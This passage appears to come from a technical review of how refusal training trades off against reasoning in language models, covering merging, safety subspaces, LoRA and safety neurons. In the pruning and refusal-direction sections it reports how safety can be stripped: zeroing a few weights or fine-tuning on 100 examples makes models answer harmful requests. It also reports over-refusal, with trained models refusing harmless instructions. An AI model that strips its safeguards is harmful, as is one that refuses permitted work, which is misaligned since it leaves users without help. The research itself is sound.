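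*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar test to find layers that have moved away from the alignment matrix. It averages each of those layers with the matching layer of a model fine-tuned on safe answers and leaves the other layers unchanged. The table compares the three methods on chat models fine-tuned on GSM8K. DirectHarm is the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

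| Model and test | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.8 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DirectHarm | 11.3 | 28.3 | 11.9 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 58.4 | 70.1 | 60.7 | 74.4 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, DirectHarm | 18.2 | 25.3 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 54.6 | 77.0 | 56.3 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DirectHarm | 14.2 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 19.4 | 10.1 |

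SafeMERGE made all three models safer than they were before fine-tuning and kept the whole gain in mathematics. RESTA lost most of that gain, and it also left Qwen2.5 less safe than SafeMERGE did. Safety and mathematics evidently did not trade off at a fixed rate.

In an ablation, Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by how far their weights had moved instead of by direction, as SafeMERGE does. Llama's GSM8K score fell to 42.1%, 36 points below SafeMERGE's, and its DirectHarm rate was 17.4%, about twice SafeMERGE's. Because SafeMERGE did better on both measures, the loss in mathematics was avoidable interference.

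It's less clear that the recovered mathematics performance reflects reasoning ability. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 54.6% here, but the same model scored about 90% on GSM8K in the OGPSA experiments, even after refusal training. Much of the rise to 77% may come from the model learning to write answers in the format the grader expected. If so, RESTA may have removed that format without harming the model's mathematical ability.

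### Merging a safe model with a reasoning model

Combining refusal with long chains of thought is harder than restoring refusals to a chat model. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ReasonAny* by merging R1-7B with a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned for safety. They compared several methods, including simply adding the task vectors and TIES, which drops small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts.

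Their own method adds only a small part of each vector, preferably 5%. For safety, it selects the weights with the largest average gradients on safety data. For reasoning, it selects the weights with the smallest gradients on reasoning data, because adding these to the base model recovered reasoning, while adding those with the largest gradients made the model collapse. It then discards any weight selected for both. All figures in the table are percentages.

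| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | Harmful answers on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 69.4 | 74.0 | 13.3 | 12.4 | 8 |
| R1-7B | 87.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 | 30.4 | 46 |
| Plain addition | 62.2 | 42.8 | 6.7 | 16.9 | 40 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 2 |
| ReasonAny | 86.3 | 69.4 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 8 |

Simply adding the vectors produced a model worse at mathematics than either parent and almost as harmful as R1-7B. If the two skills were competing for one resource, the loss in reasoning should have come with a matching gain in safety, so the result looks more like general damage. R1-7B descends from a mathematics model, so its difference from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model includes both mathematics pretraining and reasoning training, which probably made the vectors harder to add.

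The model merged with TIES gave almost no harmful answers because it gave hardly any coherent ones, so a safety score needs to be read alongside a capability score.

ReasonAny matched the safety model on HarmBench and kept nearly all of R1-7B's GSM8K score, but it lost 17 points on MATH500 and solved 10 AIME24 problems instead of 18. Testing only grade-school mathematics would have missed most of this loss. Some of the loss may come from discarding most of the reasoning vector. Yang and colleagues also ran the merge without the step that selects safety weights. The resulting model scored 76.0% on MATH500, which is better than ReasonAny, and 16.7% on AIME24, which is worse. If that run contained no safety weights, they can't account for most of the gap between ReasonAny and R1-7B.

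If a merged model keeps both abilities, then one set of weights can hold both, so refusal and reasoning don't have to compete at the level tested. As with gradient projection, this doesn't show that they use separate representations. A failed merge shows less, because the result depends on the merging rule. The same two parent models gave a GSM8K score of 62% with one rule and 86% with another. Training can also reach weights that no simple sum of the parents would produce.

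### Four tests for a safety subspace

Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE assume that the difference in weights between a chat model and its base model identifies directions that matter specifically for safety. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen2.5 models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters each.

The researchers started with two kinds of weight change. The alignment update is the difference between a chat model and its base model. The safety update is the difference between a base model and a copy fine-tuned only on answers labeled safe. They then applied singular value decomposition to each layer's update, which expresses a matrix as a sum of simple parts, each mapping one input direction to one output direction. The parts with the largest singular values account for most of the change.

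The first experiment asks whether harmful training uses the top directions more than useful training does. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems, and a separate copy on 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only the part of each new update, Δ, that lay within the top k directions of the alignment update, and measured its share of the "energy", or squared length:

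energy kept = ‖P_k·Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

P_k is the projection onto those directions. The controls were k directions drawn at random from the same decomposition and k directions from a random matrix. The retained energy rose steadily with k and was about the same for useful and harmful updates with every set of directions. Neither kind of update had more of its energy in the supposed safety directions than in the random ones.

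The effects on behavior were less uniform. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions, either the top ones or a random selection from the same decomposition. GSM8K scores are for models trained on mathematics. Harm scores, which run from 1 to 5, are for models trained on harmful answers.

| Model | GSM8K before and after training | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harm before and after training | Top quarter | Random quarter |
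|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 → 36 | 21 | 16 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 → 61 | 53 | 50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 → 72 | 64 | 63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 → 81 | 74 | 75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 → 30 | 24 | 23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In most models, the top directions accounted for more of both the mathematical ability and the harmful behavior than random directions with the same energy. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect learning in general and have no special connection to safety.

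Results from the two smallest models support this well. The pattern is more uneven in the 7-billion-parameter models. For Llama 2, the top quarter accounted for 36% of the rise in harm, against 10% for the random quarter, but 40% of the gain in mathematics, against 30%. For Qwen2.5 7B, it accounted for more of the rise in harm and none of the gain in mathematics. This evidence is weak because the gains are small and the scores have only two decimal places, but some connection to safety remains possible in larger models.

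In the second experiment, the researchers tried to filter out harm. They trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update in the top directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the GSM8K score. Deleting the top directions lowered the mathematics score more than deleting random ones did, and reduced harm at about the same rate. In the two models they checked, MMLU scores were stable and refusals of harmless questions stayed rare, so neither general damage nor over-refusal explains the result.

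A third experiment compared the updates directly, in case a safety subspace existed somewhere outside the top alignment directions. For each update, Ponkshe and colleagues took just enough directions to cover a chosen share of its energy, and measured

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀ·Q₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the directions for the two updates, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. If each update has a single direction, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, like Young's tax rate. Even random subspaces with 1,000 and 500 dimensions have an expected overlap of 0.25 in a space of 4,000 dimensions.

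The updates from harmful training and alignment never had the largest overlap of any pair, in any layer of any model. If safety had its own subspace, they should overlap most, because both change safety, in opposite directions. In chat models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. In models fine-tuned only on safe answers, the useful update overlapped most with the safety update, by a wide margin. A version of Llama 3.2 1B trained for safety with DPO gave consistent results in all three experiments.

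The last experiment applied the same measure to activations. The researchers ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model and recorded the hidden state at the last generated token. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics prompts. Replacing the mathematics prompts with harmless ones designed to test refusal gave similar results.

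### Large variation and large effects

These results may be compatible with the finding of Arditi and colleagues that one direction can switch refusal on and off, although the two seem to conflict. The overlap measure is based on the directions along which activations vary most, and activations may vary very little along the direction that determines an outcome.

Suppose activations have three coordinates. For harmful and harmless prompts alike, the first two average 0, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. The third is always 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever it is above 0.5. The average squares of the coordinates are 100, 25 and 1, so the third has 1/126, or 0.8%, of the energy.

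The first two coordinates cover at least 90% of the energy for each set of prompts, so the two subspaces are identical and their overlap is 1. Yet setting the third coordinate to zero stops every refusal, while setting the first to zero removes 79% of the energy and changes no refusals. If the model solves mathematics problems using only the first two coordinates, removing refusal won't affect its mathematics.

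The refusal direction in this example is the difference between the two averages. Difference-in-means is designed to find that difference, but the overlap measure can miss it because the measure describes each set of prompts separately.

In the weights, too, the size of a change doesn't by itself determine its effect. To first order, each part of an update changes the refusal loss by its length times the slope of the loss in that direction. A part of length 10 with a slope of 0.01 changes the loss by 0.1, while a part of length 1 with a slope of 2 changes it by 2.

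Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusal in a particular model. They dispute the stronger claim that safety has its own stable subspace, one that survives further training and that researchers can edit without affecting usefulness. Methods that filter weight updates rely on something close to this stronger claim being true.

Whether a safety direction stands out also depends on which models researchers compare. The difference between a chat model and its base model includes everything that chat training taught. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that had lost its refusals. Removing the main direction of that difference sharply reduced refusal but lowered GSM8K accuracy only from 80% to 79%. Because the comparison was designed to isolate refusal, it can't show that ordinary refusal training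 would make an equally clean change.

*LoX* (2025) makes safety more robust by strengthening the top directions of the alignment update, using as many as are needed to recover the aligned model's safety. This is compatible with the results of Ponkshe and colleagues, because directions that are enough for safety can also matter for mathematics.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, rewrite each weight matrix in coordinates based on the main directions of its input activations on safety examples. They then freeze the coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive and fine-tune the rest. After fine-tuning, a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness score of 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10% of the ordinary weights frozen, and 18.4 with half of them frozen. Freezing 10% of the coefficients in the new coordinates lowered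 the score to 14.7.

So safety can look spread out in one set of coordinates and fairly concentrated in another. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this argument. Under its assumptions, sparse autoencoder features can recover a safety subspace to any desired accuracy, while a search in the original activations always leaves some error.

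### Overlap without interference

The overlap measure also ignores half of what determines interference. The formulas of Ponkshe and colleagues compare left singular vectors, which in the usual layout of a weight matrix are the directions a layer writes to. They don't compare the inputs that trigger the writing. Suppose a refusal update adds (1, 0) to a layer's output when the input is (0, 1), and a mathematics update adds (1, 0) when the input is (1, 0):

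refusal update = [0 1; 0 0], mathematics update = [1 0; 0 0]

A semicolon separates the rows of each matrix. Both updates produce outputs in the same direction, so their overlap is 1. But multiplying the refusal update by the mathematics input, (1, 0), gives (0, 0), so the update has no effect on that input. This is the case in the gradient formula where the error signals overlap and the activations don't. NSPO works on the input side, which may be why it could protect mathematics even if the output directions overlap as much as Ponkshe and colleagues found.

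Random subspaces are also a weak baseline. A layer's activations and error signals use some directions far more than others, so any two fine-tuning runs on one model will probably overlap more than random subspaces do. Comparing two unrelated harmless skills, such as translation and poetry, would show how much overlap is normal. The mathematics training set was also five times as large as the harmful one, and the length of training may affect which directions dominate an update.

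The surprising overlap between the useful and safety updates appeared in models that had become only slightly safer. After training on safe answers, Llama 2 7B still had a harm score of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for its base model and 1.74 for the official chat model. Safe answers in that dataset can also be ordinary helpful answers, so the safety update may have mostly taught the model how to answer questions, as mathematics training would too.

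GSM8K is also too easy to represent reasoning in general, as ReasonAny's losses on harder problems showed. Ponkshe and colleagues tested no models trained for long chains of thought, so their results provide little evidence about the representations such models use on hard problems.

Finally, all their new updates came from fine-tuning every weight. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusal training restricted to a low-rank update changes the weights in directions largely perpendicular to those the original model uses most. The amount of overlap may therefore depend on how training is allowed to change the weights.

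## Refusal training with low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the number of directions in which training can change a model's weights. If full fine-tuning harms reasoning by changing the weights in more directions than refusal needs, LoRA should reduce the harm. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used LoRA to train reasoning models on the fixed-thought refusals from the original safety tax experiment, and most of the tax disappeared. Other groups have had mixed results, and in one set of experiments LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning.

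### How LoRA limits an update

LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + (α/r)·B·A

The matrix W is d × k, B is d × r, and A is r × k, where r is the rank. The scaling factor α is fixed. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 1 adjusts 8,000.

At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. For an input x, the layer's output changes by

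(W′ − W)·x = α·(A·x)·B

The update therefore responds to only one input direction, A, and changes the output only along one direction, B. Inputs perpendicular to A get the same output as before. In full fine-tuning, the gradient for a single token also has rank 1, because its entries are the products δᵢ·aⱼ. But training adds up the gradients of thousands of tokens, and the total can have a high rank.

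A low-rank update can still interfere with reasoning. The two-weight unit from the first section has only one output, so every change to its weights has rank 1, including the change (0.6, 0.8) that interferes with reasoning. LoRA limits the number of directions in an update, but training still determines which directions those are.

### The experiment on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured how widely full fine-tuning spreads its changes by using the stable rank. For an update with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest,

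stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, but small ones add little to the stable rank. An update with singular values 10, 5 and 1 has rank 3 but a stable rank of 1.26. An update with ten equal nonzero singular values has a stable rank of 10.

After full refusal training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (R1-14B), the updates in most layers had stable ranks of about 40 to 100, so the largest direction in each of these updates accounted for only 1% to 2.5% of its squared length. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that many of the other directions did nothing for refusal and disturbed weights that reasoning needs. Stable rank can't confirm this, because it depends only on the sizes of the directions, not on how they affect the model's answers.

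The researchers trained R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B with full fine-tuning for five epochs, and separate copies with LoRA for ten. The LoRA updates were rank 1 and changed only the neuron blocks. Both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. After each epoch, the researchers tested the models on harmful requests, AIME24, GPQA and two sets of programming problems (HumanEval+ and MBPP+). They averaged the scores of eight answers to each reasoning problem, which reduces the noise in the AIME24 results.

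Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe while keeping their reasoning scores close to the originals. R1-7B improved slightly, while R1-8B and R1-14B lost a little on AIME24, and R1-14B also lost a little on the programming problems. Most of the reasoning loss from full fine-tuning was therefore avoidable for these models and refusals. The study didn't include jailbreaks, so refusals trained with rank-1 LoRA could be easier to break than those from full fine-tuning.

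Some of the loss that LoRA avoided was probably over-refusal. The programming-test software normally begins each answer with a sentence introducing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that this opening pushed fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would otherwise have often refused. It also made the original reasoning models skip their thinking, so the researchers removed it. They suspect that the same opening distorted Jiang and colleagues' HumanEval scores for SafeChain, which would explain why R1-7B appeared to gain more than 20 points from refusal training.

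Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not report how often their models refused reasoning questions or how much reasoning the models generated before answering. Their scores therefore can't show whether training damaged the models' ability to reason or changed how they respond.

### How small the update can be

The researchers then varied the LoRA settings in R1-14B to find the smallest update that still worked. Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and AIME24 accuracy, and nearly the best balance of safety and GPQA accuracy. This comparison may not isolate the effect of rank, because the training setup used α = 16. If α stayed fixed, raising the rank from 1 to 4 also reduced α/r, the factor that scales each direction, from 16 to 4.

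Adding LoRA to the attention layers made little difference. The choice of matrix within the neuron blocks mattered more. Each block has three matrices. The up and gate projections both take the residual stream as input, the block multiplies their outputs together, and the down projection converts the result back into a residual-stream vector. Training only the up projection worked about as well as training all three, and better on the programming problems. Training only the gate or the down projection gave a worse balance of safety and reasoning.

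In R1-14B, which has 48 layers, training the up projection only in layers 17 to 32 matched training it in every layer on AIME24 and GPQA, and came close on programming. Training it only in layers 5 to 20 or only in layers 25 to 40 gave noticeably worse results. Xue and Mirzasoleiman connect this to the refusal direction, which is usually clearest in the middle layers.

### Surplus rank in a linear model

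To explain these results, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyze a linear model that has learned one task and then trains on another. Each task has a signal subspace containing the useful part of its inputs, and the rest of each input is weak noise. The matrix Θ_base solves the old task and Θ_ft solves the new one. The analysis assumes that the two signal subspaces are perpendicular, so the sum Θ_base + Θ_ft would solve both tasks almost perfectly.

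Full fine-tuning starts at Θ_base but doesn't end at that sum. The new task's inputs contain noise along the old task's directions, and the old weights turn this noise into small errors. Training slowly removes those weights to reduce the errors. If it continues until the loss stops falling, only Θ_ft remains and the model has lost the old task completely.

LoRA can't remove everything, because its rank is limited. If the new task needs rank r_ft, training uses that much of the rank to learn it. The surplus, Δ = r − r_ft, goes to deleting the Δ largest parts of Θ_base. With weak noise, this gives

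loss on the old task ≤ C·Δ / intdim(Θ_base)

plus a negligible term. Here C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and intdim, the intrinsic dimension, is the stable rank of Θ_base. The more evenly the old task is spread over many directions, the less each unit of surplus rank can delete.

Suppose the new task needs rank 1. One old task is evenly spread, with ten singular values of 1 and an intrinsic dimension of 10. Another is more concentrated, with one singular value of 3 and nine of 1, so its intrinsic dimension is (9 + 9)/9 = 2. The table gives the loss on each old task as a share of C, ignoring noise.

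| Training | Surplus rank | Loss, evenly spread task | Loss, concentrated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 3 | 30% | 61% |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 100% | 100% |

Too low a rank also keeps the model from fully learning the new task, because the loss on that task is at least C·(1 − r/intdim(Θ_ft)). If the new task has an intrinsic dimension of 4, rank-1 LoRA leaves at least 75% of its loss. LoRA therefore works best when the new task is low-dimensional and the old one is high-dimensional. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusal is low-dimensional and reasoning is high-dimensional, but they don't measure either dimension in a language model.

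The theorem can't show that refusal and reasoning are separate, because it assumes that the two tasks have perpendicular signal subspaces. It does explain how training on one task can destroy performance on another even when the two are separate. If the tasks required different outputs for the same inputs, a rank-1 update could do damage too.

Full fine-tuning also has to run for a very long time to erase the old task completely. Suppose the signal has scale 1, the noise has scale 0.1 and the step size is 0.1. By the paper's formula for gradient descent, each step shrinks the remaining error in the new task's weights by 20% and the old task's weights by 0.2%. After 20 steps, about 1% of the error remains and 96% of the old weights survive. After 1,000 steps, only 14% of the old weights do. Stopping early would therefore preserve most of the old task without limiting the rank of the update.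 Something similar may happen in real models, since Xie and colleagues taught s1.1-7B most of its refusals with only ten examples.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also looked for a case where LoRA should fail. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse, and tested it on reading comprehension and simple inference. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and general ability. They suggest that instruction-following has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning and so tolerates less surplus rank. But this model was also much smaller than the others and was tested on different tasks, and either difference could also explain the failure.

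### LoRA in larger chat models

Mou and colleagues had much better results with LoRA in chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is evidence that LoRA does not always fail when the ability to be preserved is instruction-following. They trained the models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers and used no general data. All figures in the table are percentages, and attack success is the share of WildJailbreak prompts that got an unsafe answer.

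| Model | Training | Attack success | MATH500 | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05 | 71.2 | 70.43 | 80.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 0.05 | 60.4 | 67.22 | 79.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.80 | 70.2 | 69.47 | 81.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30 | 45.8 | 54.48 | 68.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 0.05 | 32.6 | 9.34 | 66.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.45 | 45.6 | 53.49 | 68.40 |
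| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70 | 10.0 | 56.81 | 40.24 |
| Mistral-7B | Full | 0.00 | 0.4 | 6.25 | 38.96 |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 7.15 | 12.6 | 53.36 | 40.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 29.55 | 74.8 | 75.49 | 81.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Full | 0.10 | 59.4 | 45.18 | 71.55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LoRA | 6.10 | 71.0 | 73.25 | 80.36 |

The comparison is fairest for Llama, because both methods stopped nearly all attacks on it. LoRA preserved Llama's mathematics score, while full fine-tuning lowered it by 13 points. In the other models, 6% to 8% of attacks still succeeded after LoRA, so some of the difference in reasoning scores could come from weaker refusal training.

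Much of the performance loss from full fine-tuning again looks like over-refusal. Llama's MMLU score fell to 9.34%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Mistral solved almost no mathematics problems but lost only about one point on HumanEval. Mou and colleagues inspected the answers and found that these models often refused harmless instructions.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the models in three rounds, each adding refusals of new kinds of jailbreak. With LoRA, attack success against Llama fell from 18.30% to 10.80%, then to 5.75% and 1.50%. Llama's MATH500 score was 45.8% before training and 45.8%, 46.4% and 45.8% after the three rounds. If refusal and mathematics competed for the same representations, the mathematics score should have fallen as the model learned more refusals.

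LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, so the size of the update doesn't explain its advantage. But it changed the activations less on harmless prompts. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the directions of the update. They compared the main input directions of each update with those of the original weights, and the highest similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

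The low similarity may partly come from how LoRA is initialized. The matrix A usually starts with random values, and random directions are nearly perpendicular to any small set of chosen directions. The training data also had some effect, since LoRA updates trained on finance or code overlapped more with the original weights than the safety update did, and they lowered general performance more.

In R1-14B, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found only a slight version of this pattern. With LoRA, the updates overlapped less with the original weights in most kinds of layer, but the difference was sometimes very small. The researchers then deleted the parts of the LoRA update that lay along the 64 main input and output directions of the original weights. This made the model less safe, so they had to enlarge the rest of the update. The best resulting model beat ordinary LoRA on AIME24 and GPQA, but the method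 did slightly worse on HumanEval+.

### When LoRA does more damage

Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared their projection method, OGPSA, with LoRA and found that LoRA offered little protection. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent.

| Training | Weights trained | StrongReject | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.83 | 34.18 | 73.50 | 64.33 |
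| Supervised fine-tuning | All | 90.48 | 34.18 | 72.00 | 57.30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | LoRA | 95.54 | 32.83 | 71.50 | 51.39 |
| DPO | All | 63.60 | 31.31 | 73.43 | 63.22 |
| DPO | LoRA | 68.96 | 31.14 | 73.36 | 61.55 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | All | 95.53 | 30.98 | 72.14 | 51.94 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | LoRA | 100.00 | 21.04 | 64.79 | 29.39 |

After one stage of training, LoRA did about as much damage as full fine-tuning or slightly more. After both stages, it did far more, lowering GPQA scores by 13 points and IFEval scores by 35. The same two stages with LoRA lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's GPQA score by about as much, from 22.90% to 10.27%, and its IFEval score by even more, from 67.28% to 16.82%.

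A GPQA score of 10% is too low to come from guessing, so the Llama model must often have failed to give a valid answer, either by refusing or by ignoring the required format. Qwen's score on the factual questions in SimpleQA fell to zero. Excessive refusal training explains these results better than a loss of scientific reasoning does.

How strongly a model learned to refuse seems to have mattered more for its instruction-following than whether training used LoRA. In five of the six comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning (two models, three training recipes each), the version that scored higher on StrongReject scored lower on IFEval. With DPO on Llama, for example, the LoRA version refused less (87.35% against 97.66% on StrongReject) and kept more of its instruction-following ability (58.99% against 41.22% on IFEval).

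The opposite problem, too little refusal training, may explain one of Xie and colleagues' results. They trained s1.1-7B with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in four bits to save memory. With the original fixed-thought refusals, the model's reasoning average was 58.0%, compared with 57.8% before training. But its safety average was still 38.3%, and its scores on five of the eight benchmarks were identical to the original model's. Because training had hardly changed the model, this result isn't evidence that LoRA protects reasoning.

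QLoRA training on the refusals that s1.1-7B had restated in its own words raised the safety average to 98.7% and the reasoning average to 59.2%. Full fine-tuning on the same refusals gave 96.3% and 48.7%. This is the strongest result for low-rank training of a reasoning model, because QLoRA did better on both measures. However, the learning rates also differed, at 1 × 10⁻⁵ for QLoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning.

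### Rank and learning rate

The studies differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results, and the learning rate stands out.

| Study | Models | Refusal data | LoRA rank | LoRA rate | Full rate | Effect of LoRA compared with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Restated refusals | 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Less damage |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Reasoning, 7B to 14B | Fixed-thought refusals | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Less damage |
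| Mou and colleagues | Chat, 7B to 14B | About 4,000 safe answers to jailbreaks | 8 or 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Less damage |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Chat, 7B and 8B | 10,000 refusals | Not reported | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Mostly similar or more damage |

LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning in experiments where its learning rate was at most ten times as high. In the experiments where it mostly failed to help, its rate was 100 times as high. The four studies also differ in models and data, so they can't show that the learning rate caused the difference. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because LoRA applies its rate to B and A instead of W. But Mou and colleagues note that a high rate causes forgetting in full fine-tuning and a low rate slows learning in LoRA. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rate for full fine-tuning was 50 times that of Mou and colleagues, which may have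 made LoRA look better.

Experiments outside refusal training support this concern. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics and measured how much general ability it lost. When they compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned the most mathematics, LoRA forgot less, as earlier work had found. When they included other rates, full fine-tuning could learn at least as much as LoRA while forgetting less. In GPT-2, higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better balance between learning and forgetting, the opposite of the rank-1 result for refusals.

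*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning after Qwen2.5-1.5B has learned new facts about equally well with each. Forgetting on MMLU was 20.1% with LoRA and 21.4% with full fine-tuning, while on a medical benchmark it was 50.4% with LoRA and 46.5% with full fine-tuning. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that rank-8 LoRA lowered a reasoning model's scores on two difficult programming benchmarks more than full fine-tuning did. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning is especially tolerant of low-rank updates. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), however, LoRA caused less forgetting than five similar methods in nine of 12 settings.

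The surplus-rank theory also assumes that training uses all the available rank. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) found that LoRA updates are concentrated in far fewer directions than the chosen rank allows. A penalty that spread the updates more evenly improved the models' predictions of general text at every tested rank of 16 or more. In the linear model, using more surplus rank deletes more of the old task, so this result conflicts with the theory. Mou and colleagues also found that very low ranks could harm general performance slightly more than higher ranks, and that their 14-billion-parameter model did best at rank 16.

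Researchers could test directly whether surplus directions cause the safety tax by taking the fully fine-tuned R1-14B, keeping only the largest direction of each layer's update, and testing the model again. If it still refused and its reasoning recovered, the deleted directions must have caused the reasoning loss. Researchers would also need to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at equal refusal rates, after trying several learning rates for each. None of the refusal experiments with LoRA used a model larger than 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether a low-rank update would have prevented the 43-point loss on MATH500 in s1.1-32B.

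## Attention heads and neurons that carry the conflict

Parameter isolation trains chosen weights, neurons, heads or layers and freezes the rest, which limits the parts of the model an update can reach, whereas LoRA limits the number of directions in the update. If the safety tax comes from changing particular parts, freezing them should prevent it. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a quarter of a model's attention heads at a time. Its method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), follows several earlier attempts to find the parts of a model that produce refusals.

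### Weights that matter for refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored every weight w in Llama-2-7B-Chat by

importance = |w · ∂L/∂w|

where L is the loss on a set of answers. The score estimates, to first order, how much the loss would change if w were zero. The researchers computed it once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They then took the weights that ranked high for refusals and dropped any that also ranked high for ordinary instructions.

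Setting the remaining weights, less than 3% of the total, to zero made the model answer almost every harmful request. Its average accuracy on six short tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. That could still be a substantial loss, because guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests, three of which offer two options and three of which offer four. Removing directions instead of single weights gave a cleaner result. In one setting, the model answered 71% of plain harmful requests and its accuracy stayed at 58%. None of the six tests required the model to write out its reasoning.

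To preserve accuracy, the researchers had to leave in place the weights that refusal shares with other tasks. When they simply removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, accuracy fell to about 35%, roughly the level of guessing. Many of the weights that matter most for refusal therefore matter for other tasks too. The overlap was larger in the attention layers than in the neuron blocks.

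Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the safety-critical weights would preserve the model's refusals while they fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. After fine-tuning on 100 examples with nothing frozen, 94% of harmful requests succeeded. The rate was still 94% with 48% of the weights frozen, and 89% with 67% frozen. Fine-tuning evidently changed the model's behavior through the weights that were not frozen.

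### Safety neurons, heads and layers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after safety training with DPO. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the two models as they wrote their answers. They then copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, about 3% to 6% of the total, from the safety-trained model into the one without safety training. This gave the untrained model more than 90% of the safety that training had added. Copying the activations of 20,000 random neurons had no effect.

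The training method in this study could only scale each neuron's activation up or down. A small share of neurons was enough to produce the change, but the experiment can't show that ordinary refusal training, which can alter any weight, would use the same neurons.

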